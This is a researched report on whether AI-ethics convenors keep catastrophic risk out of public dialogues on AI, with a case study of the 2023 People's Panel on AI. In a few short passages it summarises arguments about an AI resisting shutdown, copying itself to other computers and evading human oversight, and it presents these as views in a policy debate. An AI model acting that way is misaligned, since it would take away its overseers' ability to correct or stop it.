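# Do ethics-oriented convenors of public dialogues on AI screen out catastrophic risk?

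## What is the accusation, who makes it, and what would prove it?

In a public dialogue, members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and report their views to decision-makers. Governments, universities and charities have run dialogues on issues such as climate policy and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some organisations that run dialogues on AI come from AI ethics, a field and advocacy movement concerned with bias, rights, labour, privacy and power in AI systems already in use. Critics who worry about AI catastrophe suspect these organisations of keeping that subject from participants.

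Catastrophic risk, in this dispute, is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control. Its most extreme form is extinction risk, the end of humanity, which many writers call "existential risk". Experts disagree sharply about whether any of this could happen. The accusation is about who gets to weigh that question, so it doesn't depend on which experts are right. Politicians can cite a public dialogue as evidence of what ordinary people think once they have had time and information. If thirty participants hear nothing about loss of control and their report doesn't mention it, a minister may wrongly conclude that they considered the risk and decided it was unimportant.

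### Who decides what a dialogue is about

The best-known kind of public dialogue is the citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an assembly as a group of people, randomly sampled to mirror the population, who explore a social issue and recommend policy. The wider term is mini-public, which covers any small group picked by stratified lottery to resemble the population. In a stratified lottery, organisers invite people at random, then draw from those who accept until the ages, regions, incomes and so on roughly match the census. By November 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies for public decision-making, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them.

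The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence gives an idea of the scale of these dialogues. In *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, its organisers report that forty residents of 21 states met by video over eight days, heard eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and deliberated. Only the residents were chosen by lottery. Somebody had to choose the experts, and to decide before the assembly met that its subject was "high risk" AI and what that phrase covered.

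The convenor, the organisation that starts a public dialogue, usually chooses its question, speakers and programme. A funder or public authority may name the broad topic, which the convenor turns into a remit, meaning the question or task for the participants and any stated limits. The convenor also invites the expert witnesses, who inform the participants and answer their questions. It writes the briefing papers and exercises, hires the facilitators, and often drafts the report. Some convenors appoint an advisory board to check these choices. Participants have a good deal of control over what they recommend, but much less over everything that comes before.

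Supporters of the method know about this weakness. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has helped to start such exercises, told Democracy Technologies that citizens' conventions lack legitimacy as long as they are "black boxes". She argued that people outside the room must be able to check which experts the organisers invited, what those experts told the convention and what arguments they made. A convenor could meet this standard of openness and still invite a lopsided set of experts, but outsiders could see the imbalance and press for something better.

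### How AI ethics and AI safety came apart

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from very capable AI systems. To an outsider, the name sounds like a synonym for AI ethics. Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher in quantum computing, thought so too until he took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2022 he told an audience in Texas that he had learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) retells the story and says he thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but was closer to the truth than one would hope.

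*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, by Luke Thorburn and colleagues (2023), traces the two communities to different origins. The ethics side grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The safety side goes back to problems that control theorists described in the mid-twentieth century, but its present members come largely from two newer groups. The "rationality" community gathers around online writing about how to reason well. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good and has made existential risk one of its main causes. Ethicists and safety researchers went to different conferences, used different jargon and seldom met. When some safety people did attend ethics conferences and bluntly asked why their hosts dismissed the danger of rogue AI, the hosts felt interrogated.

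An open letter turned the distance into a quarrel. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a body concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Many who worked on AI policy attacked the letter, and from then on both sides had grievances with names and dates. Thorburn and colleagues list them at some length. Ethicists say that safety people belittle their expertise, that some of them lost jobs for raising harms at companies which now spend heavily on safety, and that the money and the attention go to the wrong place. Safety people say that ethicists answer them with ridicule and that speaking up has cost them socially and at work. (The authors withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so a reader cannot check every item.)

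Thorburn and colleagues think the main real difference between the camps is how likely each believes uncontrollable AI to be. The safety side expects that someone will eventually be able to build it, while the ethics side puts the chance in the foreseeable future at close to zero. A convenor who thinks catastrophe has almost no chance of happening will not feel that anything is missing from a public dialogue that leaves it out.

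But both camps are stereotypes, as Thorburn and colleagues insist, and many people hold views from both. Häggström himself treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis. An organisation's roots in data justice or "responsible AI" are therefore weak evidence of what happened at a particular event.

### The three forms of the charge

A convenor may rule catastrophe out of scope, either in the remit or by telling participants that the subject belongs in another forum. A convenor may draw expert witnesses only from the fairness and rights community, so that nobody in the room can explain why some researchers fear catastrophe or answer questions about it. Or the convenor may allow the subject but warn participants that it is a story the industry tells to distract from the harm its products already do.

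In the last of these, unlike the other two, participants do hear about catastrophic risk, but as an idea already discredited. This kind of screening rests on the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Criticism of existential risk, from scholars such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is common enough in the popular press that *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives it a philosophical analysis.

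According to Thorburn and colleagues, ethicists make the opposite charge, that the safety side has placed sympathetic people in influential posts and framed governments' responses to AI. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related criticism of the study of existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian" approach dominates the field, that most people do not share the values behind that approach, and that it is undemocratic for a field with such values to speak for humanity. On this view, a safety-minded sponsor would be as likely as any other to bias a public dialogue.

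### Who has said it in print

Nobody appears to have set out all three parts of the charge against a named public dialogue. The obvious target would be the People's Panel on AI, a mini-public that met around the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but published complaints that name it are hard to find. Critics have mostly written about the field of AI ethics, governments, or other people who worry about AI.

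Häggström's wording comes closest to the accusation. He describes ethicists who often open a lecture by mocking scenarios that resemble science fiction and ruling them "out of scope", sometimes mentioning the Terminator films. He suspects that they began doing this to seem level-headed and, through repetition, came to believe that the subject is silly. He also reports that he set out to write about two camps that accuse each other equally but could not, because calls for the other side to step back "come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". In his experience, safety researchers hardly ever object to the work that ethicists do, but they do object to being told to stop talking.

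This proves little about public dialogues. Häggström says openly that his sympathies are with the safety side and that his psychological explanations are the most speculative part of the essay. His only evidence for the habit of opening with a disclaimer is one remark from a televised-style debate in June 2023, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called existential risk "just science fiction". He gives no count of lectures. More important, a lecture differs from a mini-public. Lecturers can choose their topic, and their listeners can go to other lectures. Members of a mini-public follow a single programme that someone else wrote, and afterwards they speak in the public's name.

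Some effective altruists make the complaint more bluntly in online discussions, though none of the comments concern citizens' panels. They describe prominent ethicists as too hostile to be persuaded and as fighting over attention that only one side can have. Others reply that safety researchers associated with the big laboratories for years, had far more influence on them than ethicists ever did, and should not be surprised at the anger.

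Two further essays also criticise groups other than the convenors of public dialogues. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* complains that factions with "concerns smaller than human extinction" took over the name "AI safety", until the people who had coined it moved on to another name. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accuses institutions of token gestures towards safety that push catastrophic risk aside, and gives the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as an example. That summit was a meeting of governments, companies and experts, and no convenor of a mini-public wrote its agenda.

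A student assembly held alongside that summit did draw something like this accusation. According to ENS-PSL's *AI in the city*, about 70 students met at the École normale supérieure on 10 and 11 February 2025, questioned experts from the summit and drafted a roadmap for AI in the service of democracy and the common good. Landemore initiated the assembly together with the school and Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen deliberations. She invited the students to imagine a future with AI in relation to work, the environment and healthcare. A worried observer who read the programme and list of speakers complained online that safety was mentioned only vaguely, and expected most later assemblies to dilute the subject too.

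Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* records that the organisation and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the summit to launch a coalition whose goal is a continuous global consultation on AI, so the complaint was about future consultations as well as that weekend's. It is still weak evidence for the charge against ethics-led convenors. The same observer wrote, from personal experience, that participants in an assembly could raise even extinction without trouble, and that organisers sometimes welcomed suggestions for the programme. Missions Publiques is also not an AI ethics body. The New York organisation 1014, which hosted an earlier event for the coalition, describes Missions Publiques as a specialist in deliberation that has run more than 1,300 mini-publics and other citizen exercises. A background in AI ethics is therefore unlikely to explain any lack of attention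 to safety at the École normale.

The safety advocate Gabriel Alfour goes further and accuses nearly everybody. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he writes that he devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to brief lawmakers directly about extinction, and that experts in AI policy warned him that politicians could not hear such things and advised him to stick to "current issues". He thinks they were wrong, and cites more than 150 briefings in the United Kingdom and 112 lawmakers who supported the campaign. A reader replied under the post that only 35 of those lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and doubted that the signatures showed much. Alfour blames a "spectre", a shared and mostly unadmitted reluctance that "consistently creates alternatives to honestly telling lay people and policy makers about extinction risks". Pressed for examples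 in the discussion, he named government AI safety institutes, organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the more cautious policy groups.

Those are safety organisations, so if Alfour is even partly right, people who take extinction seriously also leave it out when they speak to outsiders, because they want to seem respectable. This weakens the charge against ethics-led convenors, which relies on inferring that a dialogue omitted catastrophic risk because an ethics organisation ran it. The subject is missing in many places, so that inference can't be drawn from the omission and the organiser alone.

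The case against named convenors is mostly an extrapolation. Ethicists often dismiss catastrophic risk, and ethicists run public dialogues, so critics infer that the dialogues must dismiss it too. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but testing it for a given dialogue requires checking that dialogue's own papers.

### Why an absent subject is hard to prove

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people win open disputes and also prevent others from starting, by confining public debate to matters that cannot hurt them. Robert Dahl, whose studies of open decisions they were criticising, later made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he held that the people must have the opportunity to decide which matters come up for decision. Another of his criteria, "enlightened understanding",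 requires that they have an adequate chance to find out what would serve their interests.

Nearly every mini-public ever held would fail a strict reading of Dahl's rule about control of the agenda, because convenors set the question before they recruit participants. A milder version is more useful. Convenors have to set an agenda, but they should tell participants plainly what its limits are and give them some way to raise issues beyond those limits.

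Bachrach and Baratz's idea is hard to test because a debate that never happened leaves no record. Matthew Crenson found a way round this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both with badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law against the pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the standing of U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary. An equivalent test for AI would compare two panels with similar members but different witnesses. Where no such pair exists, one has to reason from a single dialogue's documents, with less confidence.

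Suppose a county gathers thirty residents for a weekend to discuss how farmers, anglers and swimmers should share the reservoir above their town. The dam wall is not on the programme, and nobody mentions it. This is omission if a resident who asked about the wall would get an answer and could write it into the report. It is exclusion if the invitation says the panel will not consider dam failure, or if a facilitator tells a resident who asks that the wall is not up for discussion that day.

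Exclusion is easier to prove than omission because it leaves a sentence one can quote. Every programme omits nearly everything, so an omission is suspicious only when the missing subject plainly falls under the event's question. For example, a panel on how to share the shoreline can leave out the dam wall, but a county panel called "What should we know about our reservoir?" has to cover it.

The county may have left the wall out because the engineer had flu, because two days were too short, because officials honestly believed the wall was sound, or because they had skimped on repairs and wanted no questions. The residents go home equally ignorant in every case, so the effect is the same whatever the intention. Showing intention requires minutes, correspondence, or something the organisers wrote about the design of this panel. An official's general opinion that dam scares are nonsense makes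 a motive more plausible but doesn't establish it. Showing effect requires knowing what the residents heard and asked, and ideally what a similar group said after an hour with the engineer. Critics of AI ethics tend to allege intention, but published documents are much better evidence of a dialogue's design than of its organisers' intentions.

### Where to look: remit, speakers, exercises, report

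Screening out here means keeping a subject from participants at any of four points in a dialogue. Each point has standards that are independent of this dispute. The most widely cited are the good-practice principles that the OECD published in 2020 in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*.

The OECD asks organisers to set a clear task, phrased as a neutral question in plain language. Convenors can still limit what the task covers, and some limits make sense. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide*, a post on an effective altruist forum, sorts possible tasks into four kinds. It argues that assemblies are well suited to articulating values, including how much risk a society is prepared to bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed,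 specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In emergencies, according to the post, citizens can set in advance the bounds within which officials may act, but cannot run the response.

A convenor has a decent reason not to ask forty lay people whether a given model could escape its operators' control, because that is a technical question. The same reason does not justify leaving out how much risk of that kind they would accept and who should be allowed to take it, because those are questions about values. Excluding catastrophic risk entirely therefore supports the accusation if the dialogue is about AI in general, but not if its remit is narrow, such as how a hospital should use AI to read scans.

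**The speakers.** Under the OECD's principles, participants should have a wide range of accurate evidence and be able to question the speakers and choose some of them. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020), Jennifer Roberts and colleagues studied the witnesses at three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland and distinguished witnesses who inform from witnesses who argue a side, two roles that organisers easily blur. A panel on AI may not need an advocate for the view that extinction is likely, but it does need somebody who can explain the view fairly and answer questions about it. If the panel includes an advocate against the view, fairness requires including one in favour.

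Job titles are a poor guide to what witnesses told participants. The US assembly heard from "computer scientists and AI ethicists", but that description doesn't show whether any of the eight witnesses discussed loss of control. A computer scientist may be terrified of it or think it absurd. Slides, recordings and briefing notes are better evidence than a list of names because they show what the witnesses covered. A panel can also be balanced without equal numbers on each side, since one well-prepared hour can give participants enough information to consider the risk.

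Much of the steering in a dialogue happens through small choices of wording. If a facilitator asks each table to rank its worries about AI using cards labelled hiring, policing, deepfakes and energy use, a participant worried about runaway AI has no card for it. A blank card would solve the problem. It also matters whether a briefing paper describes catastrophe as a disputed possibility or as "hype" before anyone has discussed it. Evidence for the industry-distraction form of the charge would appear in that description.

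The OECD wants organisers to publish their agendas, briefing documents and evidence, and to give participants the final say over the wording of their recommendations. To test the charge, one can compare what participants said with what the convenor reported. If participants raised catastrophic risk and the report dropped it, that would be about the most damaging evidence one could find. If they raised it and the report kept it, the charge is much weaker, even if no speaker had covered the subject. If they never raised it, the finding is ambiguous, because they may not have cared, or nothing they heard may have brought it to mind.

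The length of a dialogue affects all four. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings unless the organisers can justify fewer. A convenor with two days has to leave topics out, so a missing half-hour on extinction is weaker evidence of screening in a short dialogue than in a long one.

### The symmetry test

People find it hard to see a bias they share. One remedy is to keep the design of a dialogue and swap the subjects. Suppose a funder from the safety side paid for a panel on "the public and AI". Its remit leaves discrimination, surveillance and working conditions for another occasion, its eight witnesses all study loss of control, and its briefing paper mentions that some people regard talk of bias as a distraction from more serious matters. AI ethicists would almost certainly call this panel biased, and they would have a point. Anyone who agrees has to explain why it is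 acceptable for a dialogue to treat catastrophic risk the same way.

A convenor might answer that present harms have documented victims while catastrophe rests on conjecture, so a fair programme should follow the evidence and not give equal slots to unequal claims. The symmetry test requires the convenor to state and defend this argument openly, but does not refute it. The test also separates the question of how much time a risk should get from whether it should be included at all. Stronger evidence can justify giving bias five hours and loss of control one. But to justify giving loss of control no time in a dialogue whose title covers AI as a whole, the convenor would have to hold that the subject is not worth an hour of the public's time, which is close to the question experts disagree about.

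The test also applies to the accusers. A safety advocate who would happily have sponsored the imaginary panel has no principled objection to the real ones, only a preference about which subject is left out.

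## Did the People's Panel on AI put extinction risk out of scope?

The People's Panel on AI met in London in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and one of its sessions dealt with loss of human control. The timing suggests that the panel's convenor wasn't trying to keep catastrophic risk away from the public. But the panel attended the AI Fringe, a separate programme of talks whose organisers wanted to broaden the discussion, instead of the summit itself, and this is the source of much of the doubt about the panel.

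### A citizens' review

Connected by Data, a British campaign group that wants communities to have a say in how organisations use data and AI, convened the panel. Its research director, Tim Davies, got the idea from a podcast that discussed Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of voters studies a ballot measure and writes a short statement for the rest of the electorate. He circulated a rough note proposing something similar for the summit and the Fringe. On the project page, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*, he argued that AI will affect everyone, so industry, government and "elite institutional voices" should not shape the debate alone.

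The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for exercises of this kind, emailed 4,123 people on a list of volunteers to invite them to a "Citizens' Review" of the summit. About 490 were willing. The foundation drew 12 of them, and 11 took part in the week. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) describes the 12 as evenly split by gender, aged between 22 and 70, and from towns and countryside across England. Some could explain AI with confidence and others had never thought about it. They met on a two-hour video call on 25 October and then for four days in London, for more than 30 hours in all. That is roughly the minimum the OECD recommends, though members spent a good part of it listening to talks the Fringe had arranged for a general audience.

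The lottery limits what anyone can infer from the result. *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation by Connected by Data's founder, Tennison, and its research director, Davies, lists the characteristics that the draw balanced: age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation, type of area and familiarity with AI. The list does not include how dangerous people thought AI was. The panel also had only eleven members. If one adult in ten ranked loss of control as the main danger of AI, a random group of eleven would include nobody with that view about three times in ten.

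### Four tasks and no stated limit

Connected by Data asked panel members to summarise what they learned, assess it against their own hopes and expectations, envision how people might take part in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations. None of these tasks restricted the kinds of risk they could consider. A member who expected AI to escape human control could assess a summit against that expectation, just as one who expected to lose a job could. Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that facilitated the panel, described the remit even more broadly in its announcement, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), saying the panel would give its "verdict on AI" and advise government, industry, civil society and universities.

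The six bulletins that Connected by Data issued between 27 October and 17 November, the facilitators' summary findings and the independent evaluator's report contain no instruction to leave extinction or loss of control aside. In the first bulletin, Davies wrote that members would explore how well the ideas offered at the summit and the Fringe fitted "the opportunities and risks they are most concerned about". These documents do not support the charge that Connected by Data declared catastrophe out of scope, though a facilitator might still have dismissed the subject in conversation, which no published remit would show.

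The panel's remit was to give a verdict on AI as a whole in response to a summit on AI safety, which plainly includes loss of control. If the programme barely touched the subject, some explanation other than a narrow remit would be needed.

The closest thing to a limit on the panel's scope was the purpose of the AI Fringe. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the organisers state that they expanded the discussion "beyond the AI Safety Summit's focus on Frontier AI safety". Connected by Data (2024) later wrote that the Fringe began with the aim of discussing AI's effects on society now "(rather than purely existential harms)". The word "purely" suggests that the organisers meant to add subjects, and they had a fair case for doing so, since the summit was already devoting two days to frontier risks. Together, the two events gave the national debate a fuller programme than either would have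 alone, but the panel's eleven members attended the Fringe and saw only parts of the summit on a screen.

### The programme, and the summit readout

On the first day, members talked about AI they already encountered in everyday life, such as social media, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery. In the afternoon they went to the British Library for a Fringe session on why the current conversation about AI safety was needed. Safety was therefore on the panel's programme from the first day, although the session's title doesn't show how much anyone said about catastrophe.

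The choice to begin with familiar products was deliberate. To explain it, Davies (2023) argued in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that discussing the rules people want for established technologies can guide the regulation of "frontier" ones. Members asked, for instance, whether smart speakers should have different default settings for keeping recordings. This approach works well for privacy, where a new system raises much the same issue as an old one, but less well for loss of control, which a smart speaker doesn't raise because its owner can unplug it.

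The second day included hands-on sessions with ChatGPT and one-to-one conversations at the Hopes and Fears Lab, a travelling project that brings scientists and the public together. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which runs the lab, records that Connected by Data and the facilitators approached it to support the panel. Members found that ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister, because its training data ended in January 2022. Several had not realised that such a system has no live knowledge of the world. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that a facilitator summed up the effect by saying, "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful."

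Members learned something true about ChatGPT, and it was useful for anyone who thought a chatbot was an all-knowing mind. But people who fear catastrophe mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet, and the limits of a 2023 chatbot are poor evidence about those. (Chatbots that can search the web no longer have this particular limit.) On the first day, members had also learned about "model collapse", the possibility that language models get worse as they train on text that other models wrote. Davies recorded this as a threat to the technology's future development. Both lessons would tend to make powerful AI seem further away.

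The summit became part of the programme on the third day. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), members watched a recording of the previous day's closing plenary, at which the summit's working groups reported their conclusions. They also had a printed readout from the summit, but the evaluator found that they had no time to study it. The evaluation doesn't identify the readout, but it may well have been the set of summaries that the government released on 1 November.

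Those summaries are a good guide to what the panel could have discussed. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. It says that current systems are fairly easy to control and pose no existential risk, and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that substantially evade human oversight. But it also says there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems if people misused them, controlled them badly or gave them the wrong aims. The roundtable thought governments might need to restrict some frontier development, with "potentially even a pause", while research on safety continued.

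Another roundtable concluded that systems like GPT-4 already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. A group of scientists wanted developers to build in off switches that nobody could remove and to be responsible for proving their products safe. The fourth roundtable, on AI's effects on society, used the word "existential" for threats to democracy and human rights, and asked governments to include a wide cross-section of citizens on advisory boards. All of this appeared in one short document, which covered most of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety in fairly calm language.

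Much of it was suitable for lay people. The possible pause, for instance, was as much a question of values as a technical one. If the working groups reported to the plenary roughly what the government published, members heard the relevant claims at least once. But a recording of a minister reading out conclusions is a weak basis for deliberation, in which people compare arguments, ask questions and go back over what they didn't follow.

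The third day ended with an exercise called "Postcard from the Future", in which facilitators asked members to imagine the world of 2028 "if AI is going well". The postcards described cancer research, lessons tailored to each pupil, farming that reduces hunger, more freedom for people with limited mobility, and better work-life balance. One expressed the hope that, thanks to good education about AI, "the future is not frightening". Another expressed a wish for filters for harmful content and laws with serious consequences for breaking them.

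The postcard exercise asked members what success would look like, so it produced descriptions of success. Planners in many fields use similar methods to find out what people value. The bulletins don't mention a matching postcard from a 2028 in which AI had gone badly. Members discussed their fears on other days, but on the evening before they wrote their recommendations, they pictured a world without disasters.

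### What the members said

Members were worried about catastrophe, or something close to it, at the beginning. The facilitators' summary findings list "AI gets out of hand" among their first concerns. On the introductory call, members asked how safe AI was and whether it could get into the wrong hands. When asked for one word to describe their feelings, they offered "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", along with "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Tennison and Davies write that fear was the predominant emotion at the start.

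Most of the other subjects members raised on that first call were everyday concerns, including healthcare, social media, the manipulation of information, dependence on AI and the future of their jobs. During the week they became more insistent that the discussion had started in the wrong place. At a Fringe session on the public's voice, some of them asked from the floor whether it would be better to start with what is good for society than with technology. The summary findings record a similar wish to look at safety "from the right end of the telescope". Given that question, the phrase probably means starting with people and the lives they want to lead.

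The panel also drew red lines. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023), they forbid AI that increases inequality or division, profiling that undermines equality, the abuse of personal data, and the replacement of human contact where people serve society better. Members singled out judging, jury service and court decisions as work that should stay with humans. None of the red lines forbids building a system that its makers can't control. The line about courts partly overlaps with the summit's roundtable on loss of control, which held that some decisions should never pass to an AI system, but as far as the bulletin indicates, members drew it out of concern for justice and human contact.

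On the last morning the panel agreed on seven recommendations. It wanted a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south, and a British system of governance with citizens central to its decisions. It asked for public education about AI, for training and support so that nobody is left behind at work, and for a continuing national conversation in which the panel would continue to take part. Finally, it called for inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs, and for transparency from everyone involved.

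None of the seven recommendations mentions extinction, loss of control or mass death. A global governing body could deal with such dangers, and many people who worry about them want one. The transparency recommendation also suggests a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which outsiders could examine when something goes wrong. But investigators use flight recorders to learn from a crash, and people who fear extinction doubt that anyone would survive to investigate. The evaluator noted that one participant was surprised at how few concerns the recommendations expressed.

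The same morning, members reviewed the week and listed what they had been glad to hear and what they had wanted more of. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the summit, recognised the importance of AI safety, and they liked the comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* gives five entries for the second list, including the harm AI already does, particularly through social media, and "Practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

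Weapons of mass destruction are a different concern from a machine escaping human control, and they needn't threaten the whole species, but they are still a catastrophic risk by any ordinary definition. So after four days of a programme that leaned towards present-day uses, members thought they had heard too little about how to prevent a catastrophe. They had not concluded that the subject was silly or a distraction.

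Connected by Data published this the same day, in the bulletin that announced the recommendations. After the list, Davies asked whether the public could help set the agenda for future summits, "taking safety seriously both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term". If Connected by Data had wanted to bury the subject, it could easily have left that entry out. Its later accounts are more reassuring. The essay by Tennison and Davies reprints all seven recommendations and describes a journey from fear to hope, but does not mention the request for safety systems. An essay has to leave things out, but someone who read only that essay would think the panel's worries had largely passed.

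### Members' priorities or the convenor's?

The recommendation may be missing because members cared more about other things. Two details support this: healthcare and jobs were already on the list at the first call, before any of the Fringe talks, and the question from the floor was a challenge to how experts were framing the subject. The members don't sound easy to lead, either. Janet, one of the eleven, told a meeting in March 2024 that several of them had woken at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day.

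The list of questions that members drew up on the second evening is also weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. The questions were meant as a starting point for the debate, and included where people want to live, how they want to work and travel, and how to address climate change. Nobody listed survival, but the groups were looking for questions about how AI should fit into everyday life, which would not bring extinction to mind. The wording of the exercise therefore shaped the answers, much as the postcard did.

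The other explanation is that the design led members away from discussing catastrophe. The programme began with household products, taught the limits of current systems, spent most of its hours on the Fringe and left no time for the summit readout. The opinions of the convenor, Connected by Data, also fit this explanation. It had helped organise an open letter that October criticising the summit's priorities. Tennison and Davies argue that stories about AI "must also be hopeful rather than fearful" and that talking about new and complex frontier technology is a deliberate way of making it harder for people to question. In its account of March 2024, Connected by Data described people who arrive with "just uninformed 'fears' about 'robots taking over'".

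These remarks suggest that the convenor regarded fear of a takeover mainly as something that information would relieve. But both texts were written after the panel and may partly reflect what the convenor thought it had seen there. They don't establish that anyone planned the programme to produce hope. The short timetable is enough to explain some of the gaps. The team had six weeks to recruit a panel and build a programme, so it would naturally have used the talks already going on nearby, and the readout came out in the middle of the week.

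The evidence that the panel's design influenced its recommendations is clearer on public participation, a subject unrelated to catastrophe. One of the four tasks was to envision how the public might take part in decisions about AI. Three of the seven recommendations called for a formal place for citizens in decisions or a continuing conversation with them, which Connected by Data campaigns for. Members may well have wanted this anyway, as people who have enjoyed serving on a panel often do. But if they had been told to envision how society might prevent an AI disaster, they would probably have made suggestions about that too.

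The recommendations also follow the sessions fairly closely. Members heard a Fringe session on the future of work and recommended support for workers. They discussed the roles of government, industry and civil society with experts, and recommended a new system of governance. They raised climate change on the second day, complained that the Fringe's examples were limited, and listed it among the things they wanted to hear more about. Like extinction risk, it didn't become a recommendation, although an organisation like Connected by Data is very unlikely to want to hide climate change from the public.

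Both explanations are probably partly right. Members brought their own priorities, and catastrophe was among their concerns but not at the top. The programme also covered it too little for them to turn a worry into a proposal, as happened with climate. This is a real shortcoming in a review of a safety summit, and a convenor more interested in catastrophic risk would probably have noticed it, but it is far from putting the subject out of scope. Without a matching panel for comparison, nobody can tell how much the design mattered. Connected by Data could still have given this panel an extra session on loss of control, perhaps starting with an hour on the printed readout, because most members agreed to keep meeting online and Davies invited outsiders to suggest topics.

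## Who spoke to the People's Panel, and was the balance fair?

The second form of the charge is that a convenor keeps catastrophic risk out of the discussion by choosing speakers who won't raise it. Seven people from outside the organising team addressed the People's Panel directly. Members also sat in the audience for many other speakers at the AI Fringe, but Connected by Data didn't choose those speakers, so the seven are better evidence of its choices.

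| Speaker | Employer | Employer's other connection with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Renate Samson | Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI | Paid for the evaluation and sat on the advisory group |
| Alexander Harrison | Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy | Ran the AI Fringe and sat on the advisory group |
| Abeba Birhane | Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser | Helped to fund the panel |
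| Martin Tisné | Luminate, a philanthropic foundation | None apparent |
| Katie Arthur | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Organised the summit |
| Jack Stilgoe | University College London (UCL) | None apparent |
| Abigail Gilbert | Institute for the Future of Work | Contributed to the Fringe's report |

None of the seven speakers on this list worked for an AI safety organisation or for a company that develops AI models. That doesn't prove the convenors screened out catastrophic risk, because we can't be sure from the speakers' job titles what they believed or told the panel.

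### What the speakers thought about extinction

Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technologies, had proposed a "Weizenbaum test" for AI, named after Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot and later asked whether such things were good and whether anyone needed them. In the AI Fringe report, the test's questions are who will benefit, who will bear the costs and whether the technology is reversible. The test is about real-world consequences, which favours technologies that already exist. But the question about reversibility leads fairly directly to loss of control, since a system that nobody can switch off is extremely hard to reverse. We can't tell from the test whether Stilgoe thought extinction likely or absurd, but a panel member who took the test seriously could have applied it to future systems.

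Birhane is known for auditing the huge image datasets that developers use to train AI, in which she and her colleagues found racist and misogynistic material. She could speak about that harm with authority. Those findings are not evidence for or against extinction risk, and a researcher who studies such material can also worry about runaway AI.

For the other five, there is little evidence of their views except their jobs, and Arthur's case shows how poor a guide a job can be. A civil servant who briefs the public explains the government's policy, whatever she privately thinks of it. Yet the reasoning that makes Birhane a sceptic would make Arthur a voice for the safety side, because her department had organised a summit on frontier risk. If any of the seven told the panel why ministers were worried about loss of control, it was most likely Arthur, but this too is a guess from a job title.

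The evidence therefore supports the claim that none of the seven specialised in catastrophic risk, but it is too thin to show that the organisers filled the room with people who dismissed extinction. The lack of a specialist matters more than the seven's private opinions because of the questions members were likely to ask. Someone whose week had begun with smart speakers might well wonder why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Safety researchers answer that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A capable enough system, they add, might find a way, for example by copying itself to other computers. Critics reply that this assumes a machine with stable goals and a lot of freedom to act, which nobody has to build. An expert on the quality of jobs has no particular reason to know either argument.

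### What the panel heard at the Fringe, and what it missed

The Fringe ran from Monday 30 October to Friday 3 November, mainly at the British Library. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) gives Monday's theme as "AI for everyone" and Tuesday's as "Defining AI safety in practice". The panel arrived on Tuesday, so it missed Monday's discussion of how to stop AI from widening gaps in society, which was more central to AI ethics than anything on Tuesday's programme.

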